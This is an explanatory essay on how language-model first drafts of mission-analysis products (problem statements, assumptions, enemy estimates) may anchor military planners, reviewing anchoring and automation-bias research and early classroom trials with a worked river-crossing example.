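# Anchoring on AI-written problem statements, assumptions and enemy estimates in military mission analysis

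## Mission analysis, its products and the use of language models in it

Mission analysis is the stage of military planning in which a staff works out its task, situation and problem before drawing up a plan. In the US Army it is the second of seven steps in the military decision-making process (MDMP), which a commander and staff use to turn an order from above into their own order. During this step the staff produces several short documents: the mission restated in its own words, a problem statement, lists of facts and assumptions, and an estimate of what the enemy will do. A large language model, a program that generates text in reply to written instructions, can produce a readable draft of each within minutes, and officers at US staff colleges have begun to plan with such models.

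Besides saving time, a first draft written by a language model may settle what the staff takes the problem to be before there are any plans to compare, and an error at that point passes into the plans that follow. The argument for this rests mostly on psychology, design research and probability. Few published exercises have had planners work with a model, and the fullest account of model use in mission analysis recorded when students used the tool but did not test how it affected their view of the problem.

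### From the order to the commander's guidance

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists the seven steps as receipt of the mission; mission analysis; the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action; and production of the order. A course of action is one candidate plan for accomplishing the mission. The governing manual is Field Manual 5-0. It became a dedicated planning manual with its 2022 edition, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, and the Army has revised it since. Army manuals divide mission analysis into well over a dozen tasks and have numbered them differently over the years. The tasks appear below in their customary order, but in practice a staff works on several at once.

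An invented case illustrates them. A division, a force of ten thousand soldiers or more, has to cross a river. It orders one of its brigades to secure Bridge A by 06:00 so that the division can cross. Bridge B, 12 km to the north, is damaged. An enemy battalion holds Bridge A, and nobody has located its reserve, the force it keeps back to send where it is needed. Such a crossing is routine for a division. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on division planning in large-scale combat, treats it as a phase of the operation with its own plan and order.

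The brigade staff starts by reading the division's order for the purpose of the larger operation, the brigade's part in it, the units on either side and the time available. From this, the officers work out why the brigade has its task, though they write down only part of that understanding. Here the task concerns Bridge A and the purpose is to get a division onto the far bank, and it is easy to confuse the two.

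The intelligence section meanwhile begins the intelligence preparation of the operational environment (IPOE; some older manuals call it IPB), the analysis of terrain, weather, civilians and enemy. The section draws on maps, forecasts, reports and the division's intelligence products. The U.S. Army guide divides the work into four steps, which cover in turn the area itself, the effects of ground and weather, the make-up of the enemy force, and the courses of action open to the enemy. The products include an overlay that marks obstacles to movement, a situation template (a map of how the enemy would place its forces under one course of action) and an event template, which marks where and when to look to tell one enemy course of action from another. They support the enemy estimate, which describes what the enemy can do and marks its most likely and most dangerous actions. In *Planning*, Pitts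 (2025), a retired colonel who coached units at the Army's training area in Hohenfels, Germany, calls the work insufficient when a staff merely reuses higher headquarters' diagrams, or when its event template does not distinguish between the enemy's options.

Next the staff extracts its tasks. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a Marine Corps Association chart for planners, defines three kinds in terms that also fit Army usage. Specified tasks are those higher command states outright. Implied tasks are whatever else the unit must do to accomplish a specified one. Essential tasks are drawn from both groups, and the mission fails without them. Pitts uses a river crossing to show that the quality of the list depends on the thought behind it. An inexperienced staff copies "conduct river crossing" from the order into its list and moves on, which adds nothing to the plan. A better staff asks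 where the river is narrow enough and the approaches firm enough for a bridge, where a crossing is impossible, and whether the crossing comes early or late in the advance, and it uses the answers to shape the plan.

The staff then sets the tasks against the troops and equipment it has, which gives a list of shortfalls, and goes through the order for constraints: requirements or prohibitions from higher command that limit what the unit may do. For the brigade the plainest is 06:00. (The Marine Corps chart keeps "constraint" for what a unit must do and calls a prohibition a "restraint"; "constraint" covers both here.)

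The staff then identifies facts and assumptions. A fact is something the staff can support from reports. An assumption is an unproven claim that the staff treats as true because planning cannot continue without it. If the reports are good, it is a fact that an enemy battalion holds Bridge A. The brigade does not know where the reserve is or how soon it could reach the bridge, but it cannot plan an attack without assuming an arrival time. In *MDMP & Risk*, Barton (2025), an Army major who teaches on the course for captains, proposes an addition to the doctrinal tests. A staff should list only assumptions that present a challenge or an opportunity, Barton argues, because a long list of things that are merely likely hides the few that matter.

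The staff also uses these lists to develop several smaller products. It starts its risk assessment. It proposes the questions the commander must have answered in order to decide, such as where the enemy's reserve is, and identifies the facts about its own force that the enemy must not learn. It makes a first collection plan, sends scouts and sensors to look for the answers, and revises its timetable.

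The staff then writes the two sentences that most people will remember, the problem statement and the restated mission. The problem statement describes briefly what stands between the present situation and the desired one. The restated mission sets out who must do what, when, where and why. The staff briefs both to the commander with the rest of its analysis. The commander approves or changes the mission and issues an intent (the purpose of the operation, its key tasks and the end state) and guidance for the courses of action. The staff also sets the criteria for comparing those courses of action later, and sends a warning order so that subordinate units can begin planning from the brigade's account of the problem.

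Field Manual 5-0, as Pitts cites it, proposes spending 30 percent of the available planning time on mission analysis and 20 percent on developing courses of action. A brigade with six hours to plan would therefore have a little under two hours for all the work described above. Pitts reports that staffs tend to jump straight to courses of action instead, and that the staffs he observed had usually just formed and were going through the process for the first or second time. Kuczynski (2023) similarly notes in *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning* that staffs at the Army's training centres do better when they have practised the process beforehand. A tired, inexperienced staff with about two hours to write a dozen documents has good reason to want a draft to start from.

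The products of mission analysis also depend on one another. Barton argues that the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the comparison criteria are nearly the same content in three formats, and that the same people should write them together, starting from the critical assumptions. In his worked example, an armoured battalion expects a counterattack thirty minutes after it starts to breach an obstacle. The problem statement includes this estimate, the listed risks include failing to set up a defence before the counterattack, and he suggests thirty minutes as the benchmark for scoring each course of action later. Writing the products together in this way is good practice because it keeps the staff's attention on what could defeat the operation. However, if the thirty-minute estimate is wrong, all three products will be wrong in the same direction.

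Joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, use the joint planning process, which has its own mission analysis step. The Marine Corps process has six steps and begins with "problem framing", which covers most of the same tasks but centres on a design methodology. The commander and planners describe the current and desired states of the situation and define the set of problems that separates the two, while the staff supports them by analysing tasks, assumptions and limitations. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) reserves the joint process for strategic plans and operational-level campaigns. The service is planning a major revision or complete rewrite of that publication, so these details may change.

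### The frame and the first draft

A frame is the account of a situation that determines what counts as the problem, what is relevant and what is left out. Every staff has one by the end of mission analysis, even if no one has written it down as a frame. The restated mission, the problem statement, the assumptions and the enemy estimate are its visible parts.

Suppose the brigade's operations officer pastes the division order into a model and asks for a problem statement. The model might reply that the brigade must defeat an enemy battalion and seize Bridge A before 06:00. Nothing in this statement is false, but it omits the division's crossing, and with it any reason to ask whether Bridge B could be repaired or whether the river has a third crossing site. It also omits the missing reserve. If the staff then spends twenty minutes arguing over "seize" and "secure", it will improve the wording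 without changing the scope. When it turns to courses of action, it will probably produce several ways to attack Bridge A, and comparing them cannot show that they all answer too narrow a question.

In psychology, anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgment beyond what that answer's value as evidence justifies. A draft based on the order and sound doctrine is a kind of evidence, so a planner who moves toward it may be reasoning well, provided the shift is no larger than that evidence justifies.

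Military writers have long agreed with the general part of the claim, that early mistakes do the most harm. The U.S. Marine Corps calls problem framing the most important step in planning, because no amount of later work can solve a problem that planners have misidentified. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects and circulates the Army's experience from exercises and operations, warns in a handbook on the MDMP that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors "become increasingly problematic as planning continues". These judgments rest on experience rather than measurements, but they are consistent and the mechanism is easy to understand.

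The claim that a language model's draft makes the danger worse is an inference, and there are reasonable objections to it. Human staffs also anchor on each other's ideas, and a commander or a confident operations officer can quickly fix how a staff frames a problem. Doctrine also allows staffs to revisit mission analysis. The U.S. Marine Corps expects planners to return to problem framing when they learn something in later steps, and it lists reframing as a standing activity throughout planning and execution.

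Using a language model changes how the products are written. In an ordinary staff, the intelligence section writes the enemy estimate, the logisticians work out the shortfalls and a planner drafts the mission, each from a partly separate reading of the order. When their papers conflict, the staff learns that someone has misunderstood something. When a model drafts the whole set from one prompt, the papers can agree because they share an origin, and a reader may easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Barton's advice to write the linked products together carries a milder form of the same risk, because the people writing them still have to argue with each other first.

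### What tools staffs have

By mid-2026 US forces were using AI in planning real operations. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, officially confirmed this, and she names the Maven Smart System among the systems in use. But her account of Maven is about how fast forces find, track and strike targets, which is a different activity from writing a problem statement.

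Delaporte's evidence from military education comes closer. The Army's Command and General Staff College ran an AI-assisted wargame in November 2025, and according to an article she quotes, the AI made the exercise faster and helped novice planners use doctrine in more depth. The same article proposes making such wargames the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. It also proposes that every field-grade officer learn to build retrieval agents, models that look up documents before they answer, on platforms such as Vantage, the Army's data platform. Delaporte does not report that the college has adopted either proposal. A wargame also tests an existing course of action, so even a successful one comes after the problem has been framed.

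Elsewhere in the Army, officers who write doctrine at Fort Leavenworth were using a generative AI tool in February 2026, one of them to find a historical vignette, according to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*. There is less evidence about allied staffs. Delaporte reports that French exercises such as ORION 26 tested supply, repair and medical support, but she mentions the conversational assistant only as something she thinks could help. None of these accounts gives the number of brigade or division staffs that draft mission analysis with a model, and the latest dates from June 2026, so it is unclear how far the practice had spread by the autumn.

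### The trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College

The most useful observation of planners using a language model comes from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a school for mid-career officers. In the 2024–25 academic year the college ran five planning exercises under the joint planning process, and in four of them a small number of students had access to a language model tool. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the course, describes the results. It draws on surveys in which students reported their own use and on the vendor's record of usage rates.

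Students were far more likely to use the tool early in the process, especially in mission analysis. Use declined in the later steps, but the students who kept using the tool reported better answers there. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students were a self-selected group who had learned to work with it.

The usage records and surveys complement each other, since the records do not depend on memory and the surveys give some idea of the students' reasons. But the article gives neither the number of students nor the usage rates, so readers cannot tell how large a difference "far more likely" describes. It is also uncertain why students used the model more in the early steps. Chapa and Cantu connect the early use with divergent thinking, the widening of the range of ideas that mission analysis calls for before planners sort and narrow them. They also report that most participants struggled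 to get anything meaningful out of the tool, that enthusiasm soon turned to frustration, and that students tended to settle questions by talking to one another. Any of these could make use decline as an exercise goes on, whatever the step. The timing matters more here than the cause, because students used the model most at the stage where the frame takes shape.

Chapa and Cantu also found that students used the tool more when they worked outside their own specialty. In the earlier exercises, teams were small, so students often had unfamiliar jobs. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult the model when he was assigned to be a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, felt less need for the tool, and often found its answers redundant when they used it. But that exercise also had bigger staffs and came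 after months of experience with the tool, some of it discouraging, so the difference may not be due to specialty alone. The artillery officer's account supports the finding, but it is only one person's experience.

His behaviour was sensible. A model is more likely to know the basics of a field than to teach an expert something new, and a beginner gains more from the basics. But a beginner is also less able to check them. An artillery officer who calls a model's paragraph on artillery redundant has checked it against fifteen years of experience. When he reads its paragraph on fuel supply, he has nothing to compare it with and cannot tell a wrong consumption rate from a right one. If the finding holds, staffs will rely most on the model's first draft where they are least able to correct it. Delaporte similarly worries that less experienced users are particularly exposed to automation bias,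 the tendency to follow a machine's output in preference to contrary evidence or one's own checking. Models newer than those of 2024–25 will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but this will do little to help readers spot the ones that remain.

The trial did not test this last step. Chapa and Cantu report no comparison between the mission analyses of students with and without the tool, and no count of errors that passed from a model's answer into a plan. Their purpose was to find out how to get more use from the tool, so they recommend prompt templates that planners write in advance and fixed checkpoints, starting at initial mission analysis, where teams must bring in the model's output. They also want team members to compare their own analysis with the model's recommendations. This advice deserves more emphasis than they give it, because it presupposes that the members have done an analysis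 of their own. A team under time pressure that opens the template first skips that analysis and has nothing independent to check the model's draft against.

The mismatch between job and expertise also occurs outside the classroom. Harrell finds that a division's plans cell has nine authorised posts, none of them for protection or for command and control. The cell that plans the next fight has five and relies on specialists from other sections, but in the exercises he describes they mostly stayed in those sections or contributed little. Someone on such a staff still has to write the paragraph on protecting the crossing site from air attack, and it may well be an infantry officer using a language model.

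## How a first draft shifts the judgment of those who read it

The brigade planning to take Bridge A does not know how soon the enemy's reserve could reach it. Suppose an intelligence officer with no figure in mind reads a language model's draft estimate of six hours, thinks it too short, and settles on nine. Had the draft given eighteen hours, the same officer might have settled on fifteen. Psychologists have produced such shifts since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions. They have found the shifts harder to explain, which matters to a staff because the explanation affects which remedies are likely to work.

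### Why a first answer pulls

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people received an arbitrary number between 0 and 100 and judged whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower. They then estimated the percentage, and those who had received a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number they have, move in the right direction and stop too soon. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) added that people stop early because they often have a range of acceptable answers and stop at the edge nearer the starting number. An officer who would accept any estimate between nine and fifteen hours therefore stops at nine when the draft gives six, and at fifteen when it gives eighteen.

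This account only works when the first number lies outside the acceptable range, as Strack and Mussweiler pointed out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), but plausible numbers also shift estimates. In a study they cite, figures between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted people's estimates for a house with a listing price of $74,900. Strack and Mussweiler proposed that the comparison itself causes the effect. To judge whether a quantity could have a certain value, people imagine that it does and search their memory for knowledge that fits. That knowledge then comes to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. An officer who asks himself whether the reserve could arrive in six hours thinks of the paved road and the unit's high readiness. When he writes his own figure, he easily recalls those reasons and may not yet have thought of the cratered junction.

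They tested this on 32 students at the University of Würzburg. The students judged, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (for others, 25 metres), and then estimated either its height or its width. If the number alone caused the effect, switching from height to width should not have mattered. But the high-anchor group's estimates were 1.75 standard deviations above the low-anchor group's when both questions concerned the same dimension, and only 0.24 above when the dimension changed. These sizes are rough, with about eight students in each condition, but the contrast is hard to explain by the number alone.

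Anchoring may also occur because people assume a questioner mentions a number for a reason, a possibility Mussweiler (1997) considered in *Anchoring Effects and the Applicability of Anchor-Consistent Information*. Strack and Mussweiler tried to rule this out by telling students that the numbers were random. A planner who reads a model's draft is not told this, so the explanation could still apply.

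The explanations are compatible, and Strack and Mussweiler accept that people may adjust from an implausible anchor. For a written problem statement, though, selective recall is the better candidate because it requires only a claim that the reader considers as possibly true, while adjustment requires a scale. Applying selective recall to prose is an inference, since Strack and Mussweiler's experiments used numbers.

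### What a problem statement can trigger

Three other effects resemble anchoring. In a framing effect, different wording of the same facts changes people's choices. For example, a staff may judge a plan more kindly when it "keeps two of three bridges" than when it "loses one of three". In fixation on an example, people who have seen a sample solution reproduce its features even when they are trying to produce something different. Automation bias, unlike the others, requires the source to be a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, follow earlier researchers in dividing it into errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no alert).

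A single draft could trigger anchoring, framing, fixation and automation bias. Take the statement "The brigade must defeat an enemy battalion and seize Bridge A before the reserve arrives in six hours." The six hours can act as an anchor, and the word "defeat" frames a river crossing as a fight. If every later version the staff writes still has an enemy, a bridge and a deadline in that order, the staff has probably fixated on the example. If nobody asks about the division's crossing because it was missing from the model's draft, that is an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Putting a captain's name on the same text could separate automation bias from the other three effects, because it should shrink while they persist.

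Omissions are probably the most dangerous of these errors in mission analysis. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman also devised a way to measure anchoring. They asked one group for estimates without any anchor, and set their low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The anchoring index divides the distance between the anchored groups' answers by the distance between the anchors. If officers who read "6 hours" give a median of 9, and officers who read "18 hours" give a median of 15, then:

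anchoring index = (15 − 9) / (18 − 6) = 0.5

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. At 0.5, each extra hour in the draft's estimate adds half an hour to the readers' typical estimate.

The weight of advice describes one person. An officer estimates 12 hours, learns that a model's estimate is 6, and changes his own to 8:

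weight of advice = (8 − 12) / (6 − 12) = 0.67

The officer has moved two thirds of the way from his own estimate of 12 to the model's figure. This fraction can be calculated only if he made an estimate before he saw the model's. The anchoring index doesn't require an earlier estimate, but it does require groups who read different drafts. Neither measure can be calculated for a staff whose members all read the same draft before making their own estimates.

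Neither number can be applied directly to text. The judgments that Mussweiler, Englich and Strack list in *Anchoring effect*, from house prices to the likelihood of nuclear war, are nearly all numbers or ratings, and there is no midpoint between "seize Bridge A" and "get the division across the river". Researchers who study writing therefore use other measures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests counting how many of a model's words or suggestions the user adopts, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of similarity between texts. These measures are useful for essays but can mislead badly in mission analysis, where a planner can reopen the whole problem just by changing "Bridge A" to "a crossing site", while another who rewrites the entire sentence may still plan to attack Bridge A.

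### When following the draft is the right thing to do

Whether a weight of 0.67 shows bias depends on how accurate the model's estimates are compared with the officer's. Suppose the officer's estimates of arrival times typically miss by four hours and the model's by two, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The most accurate combination gives the model a weight of 4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8, so the officer moved too little. If those typical errors are reversed, the best weight is 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2, and the officer moved far too much. Readers' reactions to a draft don't show how accurate it was, so researchers need separate evidence of its accuracy before they can call a shift bias.

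*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* defines overreliance as using a model and not achieving the outcome one wanted. That definition is workable for a quiz but awkward for war, because a brigade can follow a sound estimate and still lose a bridge when the enemy commander does something unlikely. A fairer test is whether the draft deserved as much weight as it got, given what the staff knew at the time.

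Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung as a hospital system introduced an AI tool. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged; by the second year they rejected 12 percent. This could be learning or complacency, and the agreement rate alone can't show which. Follow-up scans provide a partial check. Where radiologists had overruled the tool to diagnose a clot, 54 percent of follow-up scans within 30 days led both radiologist and tool to agree that there was none, although treatment may have dissolved some clots in between. Planners have no such check on a problem statement. The nearest equivalent might be to have a few experienced planners write their own statement from the same order before they see the model's.

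### People who read a model's answer

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine, where cases have known answers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a planning staff's situation, a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. Twenty-seven of them read the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then read it and could revise. Physicians who read first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent after revision, against 75 percent for physicians with conventional resources only. The trial was too small to detect a three-point gap between the first two groups. However, physicians who read the analysis first scored 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis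 and next steps, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

This result does not settle the worry about first drafts, because the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. The physicians may have anchored heavily and benefited, since moving towards the model's answer usually improved their own. Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong answers, so their averages cannot show what happens when the draft is bad.

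*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40. On images with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions were categories on a form, not prose, and no language model produced them. But the experiment shows that a run of good answers followed by a bad one can mislead even experts, and a staff that has used a model successfully for a month is in much the same position.

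Novices and experts also differ in how much they benefit from language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the work of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the lists contained biased answers. Chapa and Cantu's students were in a similar position to the less experienced physicians when they worked outside their own specialty.

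A model's answer can also make people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, and 44 percent in a replication. People who could ask an AI declined substantially less often, though they were still free to do so. In a version where participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, AI advice nearly doubled their reported confidence. For the brigade, "we do not know where the reserve is" is an important finding, because the scouts then know to look for it. A fluent AI-written paragraph that gives a location could easily replace that finding.

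Some studies in more natural settings or on different kinds of decision report null results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial in which an analysis of physicians' notes could not reliably distinguish consultations with the chatbot's help from those without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though physicians could still have absorbed an idea without it showing in their notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used model-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all those they did use. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 572 online participants, in which discussing a charitable donation with a language model did not change how much money people gave. Participants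 had stated a preference before the conversation, and the decision concerned their values rather than facts.

### Evidence from people in uniform

None of those participants was acting as a military planner. The experiments with soldiers and cadets concern targets, and their results are more reassuring. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent.

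Those percentages understate the AI's influence, because the totals behind them appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when its testing was described as unfinished, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. A good part of the apparent automation bias here may therefore be ordinary deference to a credible source.

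These rates don't describe a planning staff. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, the task was to match shapes, and everyone answered before seeing any advice. Horowitz says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the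 information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

This is good evidence about strikes, but it may not apply well to drafts. A person who approves a strike knows that lives depend on the answer, while a tired major correcting a paragraph may not feel that anything has been decided yet. The evidence on officers' experience with drafted text comes from classrooms at the Marine Corps college and, in some episodes, at the US Army War College, not from controlled trials.

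### Writing first and arguing against the draft

The obvious remedy is to have planners write their own answer before they open the model's. An experiment with 289 online workers, reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), supports the principle. Some workers saw an anchor before the background material and others saw it afterwards, then all gave an estimate. The score was the estimate's distance from the anchor divided by the distance between the anchor and the true value, so a lower score meant a stronger pull (the reverse of the index above). It averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. The paper gives the difference as 0.52 standard deviations, but its means and spreads imply nearly 0.8. Either way, reading the order before the draft should help if the result holds for prose.

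Writing one's own answer before reading the AI's has drawbacks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to the ten and a half minutes physicians otherwise spent on each case, though that difference could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. The scores for diagnosis and next steps suggest that writing first may also reduce accuracy when the model is good. And people can hold on to a poor first answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) had participants answer, read an AI analysis and then revise if they wished. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but in 59 percent of cases people did not change their beliefs at all. Some of those who did revise made their answers worse, for instance because the analysis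 drew their attention to one striking detail, so answering first does not fully protect people from a persuasive text.

The most useful practical finding from the physicians' trial is that a physician's answer can shift the model's analysis. When the model received that answer along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of the sampled cases, against 3 percent when it worked first. The sample was only 58 cases, but a staff can easily act on the finding by keeping its own draft out of the prompt. Otherwise, officers may mistake the model's repetition of their ideas for an independent second opinion.

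According to the theory of selective recall, a first answer brings supporting reasons to mind. If so, considering the opposite, which means deliberately searching for contrary reasons, should weaken that answer's influence. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this on experts who estimated prices in a real-world setting, and reported that listing arguments against the anchor reduced its influence. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and the contrary arguments were additive, which suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's pull without eliminating it. The exercise takes little effort, but it works only for people who know enough to think of good objections. If the draft is right, the exercise will also push readers away from a correct answer.

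Asking the model to explain its answer is less promising. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. Selective recall would predict this, because an explanation adds reasons in favour of the answer. A staff that has to argue against "seize Bridge A" would do better to ask why the division wants the bridge, and in what circumstances taking it would not get forces across the river.

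## The restated mission and the problem statement

The division wants Bridge A because its other brigades have to cross the river. Its order gives that reason, but perhaps in the paragraph on the division's own mission, many pages before the list of tasks to subordinate units that contains the brigade's task. Someone on the brigade staff has to combine the task and the reason in a sentence or two, and most of the staff will then work from those sentences and seldom reopen the order.

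Officers have begun to ask models to draft problem statements. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), an advice article for staff officers published by From the Green Notebook, suggests asking a model for an initial problem statement before the first planning session of the MDMP, when nobody has yet analysed the order.

Three captains, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, describe a fuller use of models in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and another drafted mission analysis products for the staff to refine. The brigade issued a complete warning order within an hour of receiving one. The captains write that a staff with a structured draft "behaves fundamentally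 differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, but they don't compare the problems that the two staffs would identify.

### From a long order to two sentences

A language model works from the text it receives, which here is the order and an officer's instruction. An order with its annexes can be very long, so many systems first divide it into passages and give the model only those that seem to match the request. The model then generates its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it, including the officer's wording and the model's own opening words.

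The restated mission has a fixed form, so the model mostly fills in who, what, when, where and why. A single line in the division's order supplies the first four: the brigade, its task, 06:00 and Bridge A. The "why" may have to come from another passage. If the system has not given the model that passage, the model may omit the purpose or write a phrase that would suit almost any attack, such as "to enable future operations".

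The problem statement is less standardised. Spurlin (2017), in *The Problem Statement*, noted that Army doctrine at the time required staffs to identify the problem but set no format for stating it. Doctrine did tell them to consider how the present situation differs from the desired one and what prevents the force from getting there. Spurlin, a retired officer who teaches at the Command and General Staff College, suggests also asking "why?" repeatedly to find the wider difficulty behind each obstacle. A model can answer all of these questions fluently, but with no format to follow, its answer probably depends more on the prompt and on stock phrases from its training.

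### A task without its purpose

"Seize Bridge A by 06:00" and "get the division across the river" both sound like the brigade's job, but different plans satisfy them.

| Plan or outcome | "Seize Bridge A by 06:00" | "Get the division across the river" |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade takes Bridge A intact | Satisfied | Satisfied, if the brigade can hold it |
| The brigade takes Bridge A after the enemy has blown a span | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
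| The brigade pins the enemy at Bridge A while engineers repair Bridge B | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if the repair is quick enough |
| The brigade opens a third crossing site with military bridging | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if the banks and equipment allow it |

The narrow statement rules out two workable plans. A brigade could also satisfy it and still fail, by standing on a broken bridge at 05:45. A staff working from this statement has little reason to ask how to stop the enemy from destroying the bridge.

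The brigade must still follow its orders under the wider statement. The division told it to secure Bridge A, and may have planned artillery, traffic routes and a second brigade's movements around that bridge. The division may also control the engineers needed to repair Bridge B. But the wider statement gives the brigade a reason to raise the alternative early. If the repair takes eight hours and the brigade asks for engineers at 20:00, Bridge B could be open by 04:00. If the idea first comes up at midnight, after the attack has stalled, the bridge will not open until 08:00. A statement can also be too wide. "Defeat the enemy in the region" would allow even more plans, but most would be beyond a brigade's power. For this brigade, a useful statement names the purpose one step above its task.

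Human staffs also leave out purposes. Spurlin warns that people who have worked on a problem tend to shorten the statement too much, because they already know background that other readers don't. But an officer who leaves the crossing out of the sentence may still have it in mind, and a colleague can ask him about it. If a model drafted the sentence and nobody has read the whole order closely, there may be no one to ask.

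### Solutions, lists and echoes

Spurlin advises staffs to leave what the unit must do out of the problem statement, because including part of a solution biases the search for one. This is difficult even in his own example, which opens with the question of how an armoured brigade "seizes" crossing sites along a river. That wording already assumes an attack, although the example leaves the choice of sites open and explains what they are for. Some of this is unavoidable, because a division's solution becomes its brigade's problem. The staff can still separate what the division decided from what the drafter added. The division decided on Bridge A. If the draft adds "defeat the enemy battalion", it rules out bypassing the battalion or making it withdraw, a restriction that no one in authority chose.

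Some evidence suggests that models add solutions in this way. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) gave ChatGPT-3.5 a NASA design challenge, a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. They asked it to identify the stakeholders, meaning the people, organisations, systems and conditions that the mission must take into account. They ran the task 25 times in separate conversations and compared the answers with their own list of 12. On average, the model found 6.8 of the 12. It also named 4.8 that were too specific for that stage, often a particular facility or group that would matter only once someone had chosen a design. It gave an outright wrong entry about once every five runs.

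The model is obsolete, and a list of stakeholders is not a problem statement, so the rates are weak evidence about current tools. The mix of errors is more useful, because a reviewer who checked only for false entries would have passed most of these lists, although each lacked about five of the expected stakeholders. The model consistently missed the United States government, among others, even though it pays for the mission. This resembles a brigade's draft that leaves out the division's purpose, but only by analogy.

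A draft can also include every demand and still hide the conflicts between them. The brigade has to be quick, which favours heavy fire on the defenders, but it also has to keep the bridge standing, which limits that fire, and have enough troops left to face the reserve. A model might write that the brigade must "balance speed, protection of infrastructure and preservation of combat power while considering terrain, enemy and civilians". Everyone can agree with that because it doesn't say how these demands conflict. It would be more useful to say that the brigade may be unable to take the bridge by 06:00 without using fires that could destroy it. The commander can then decide whether to accept more casualties, risk the bridge or ask the division for more time.

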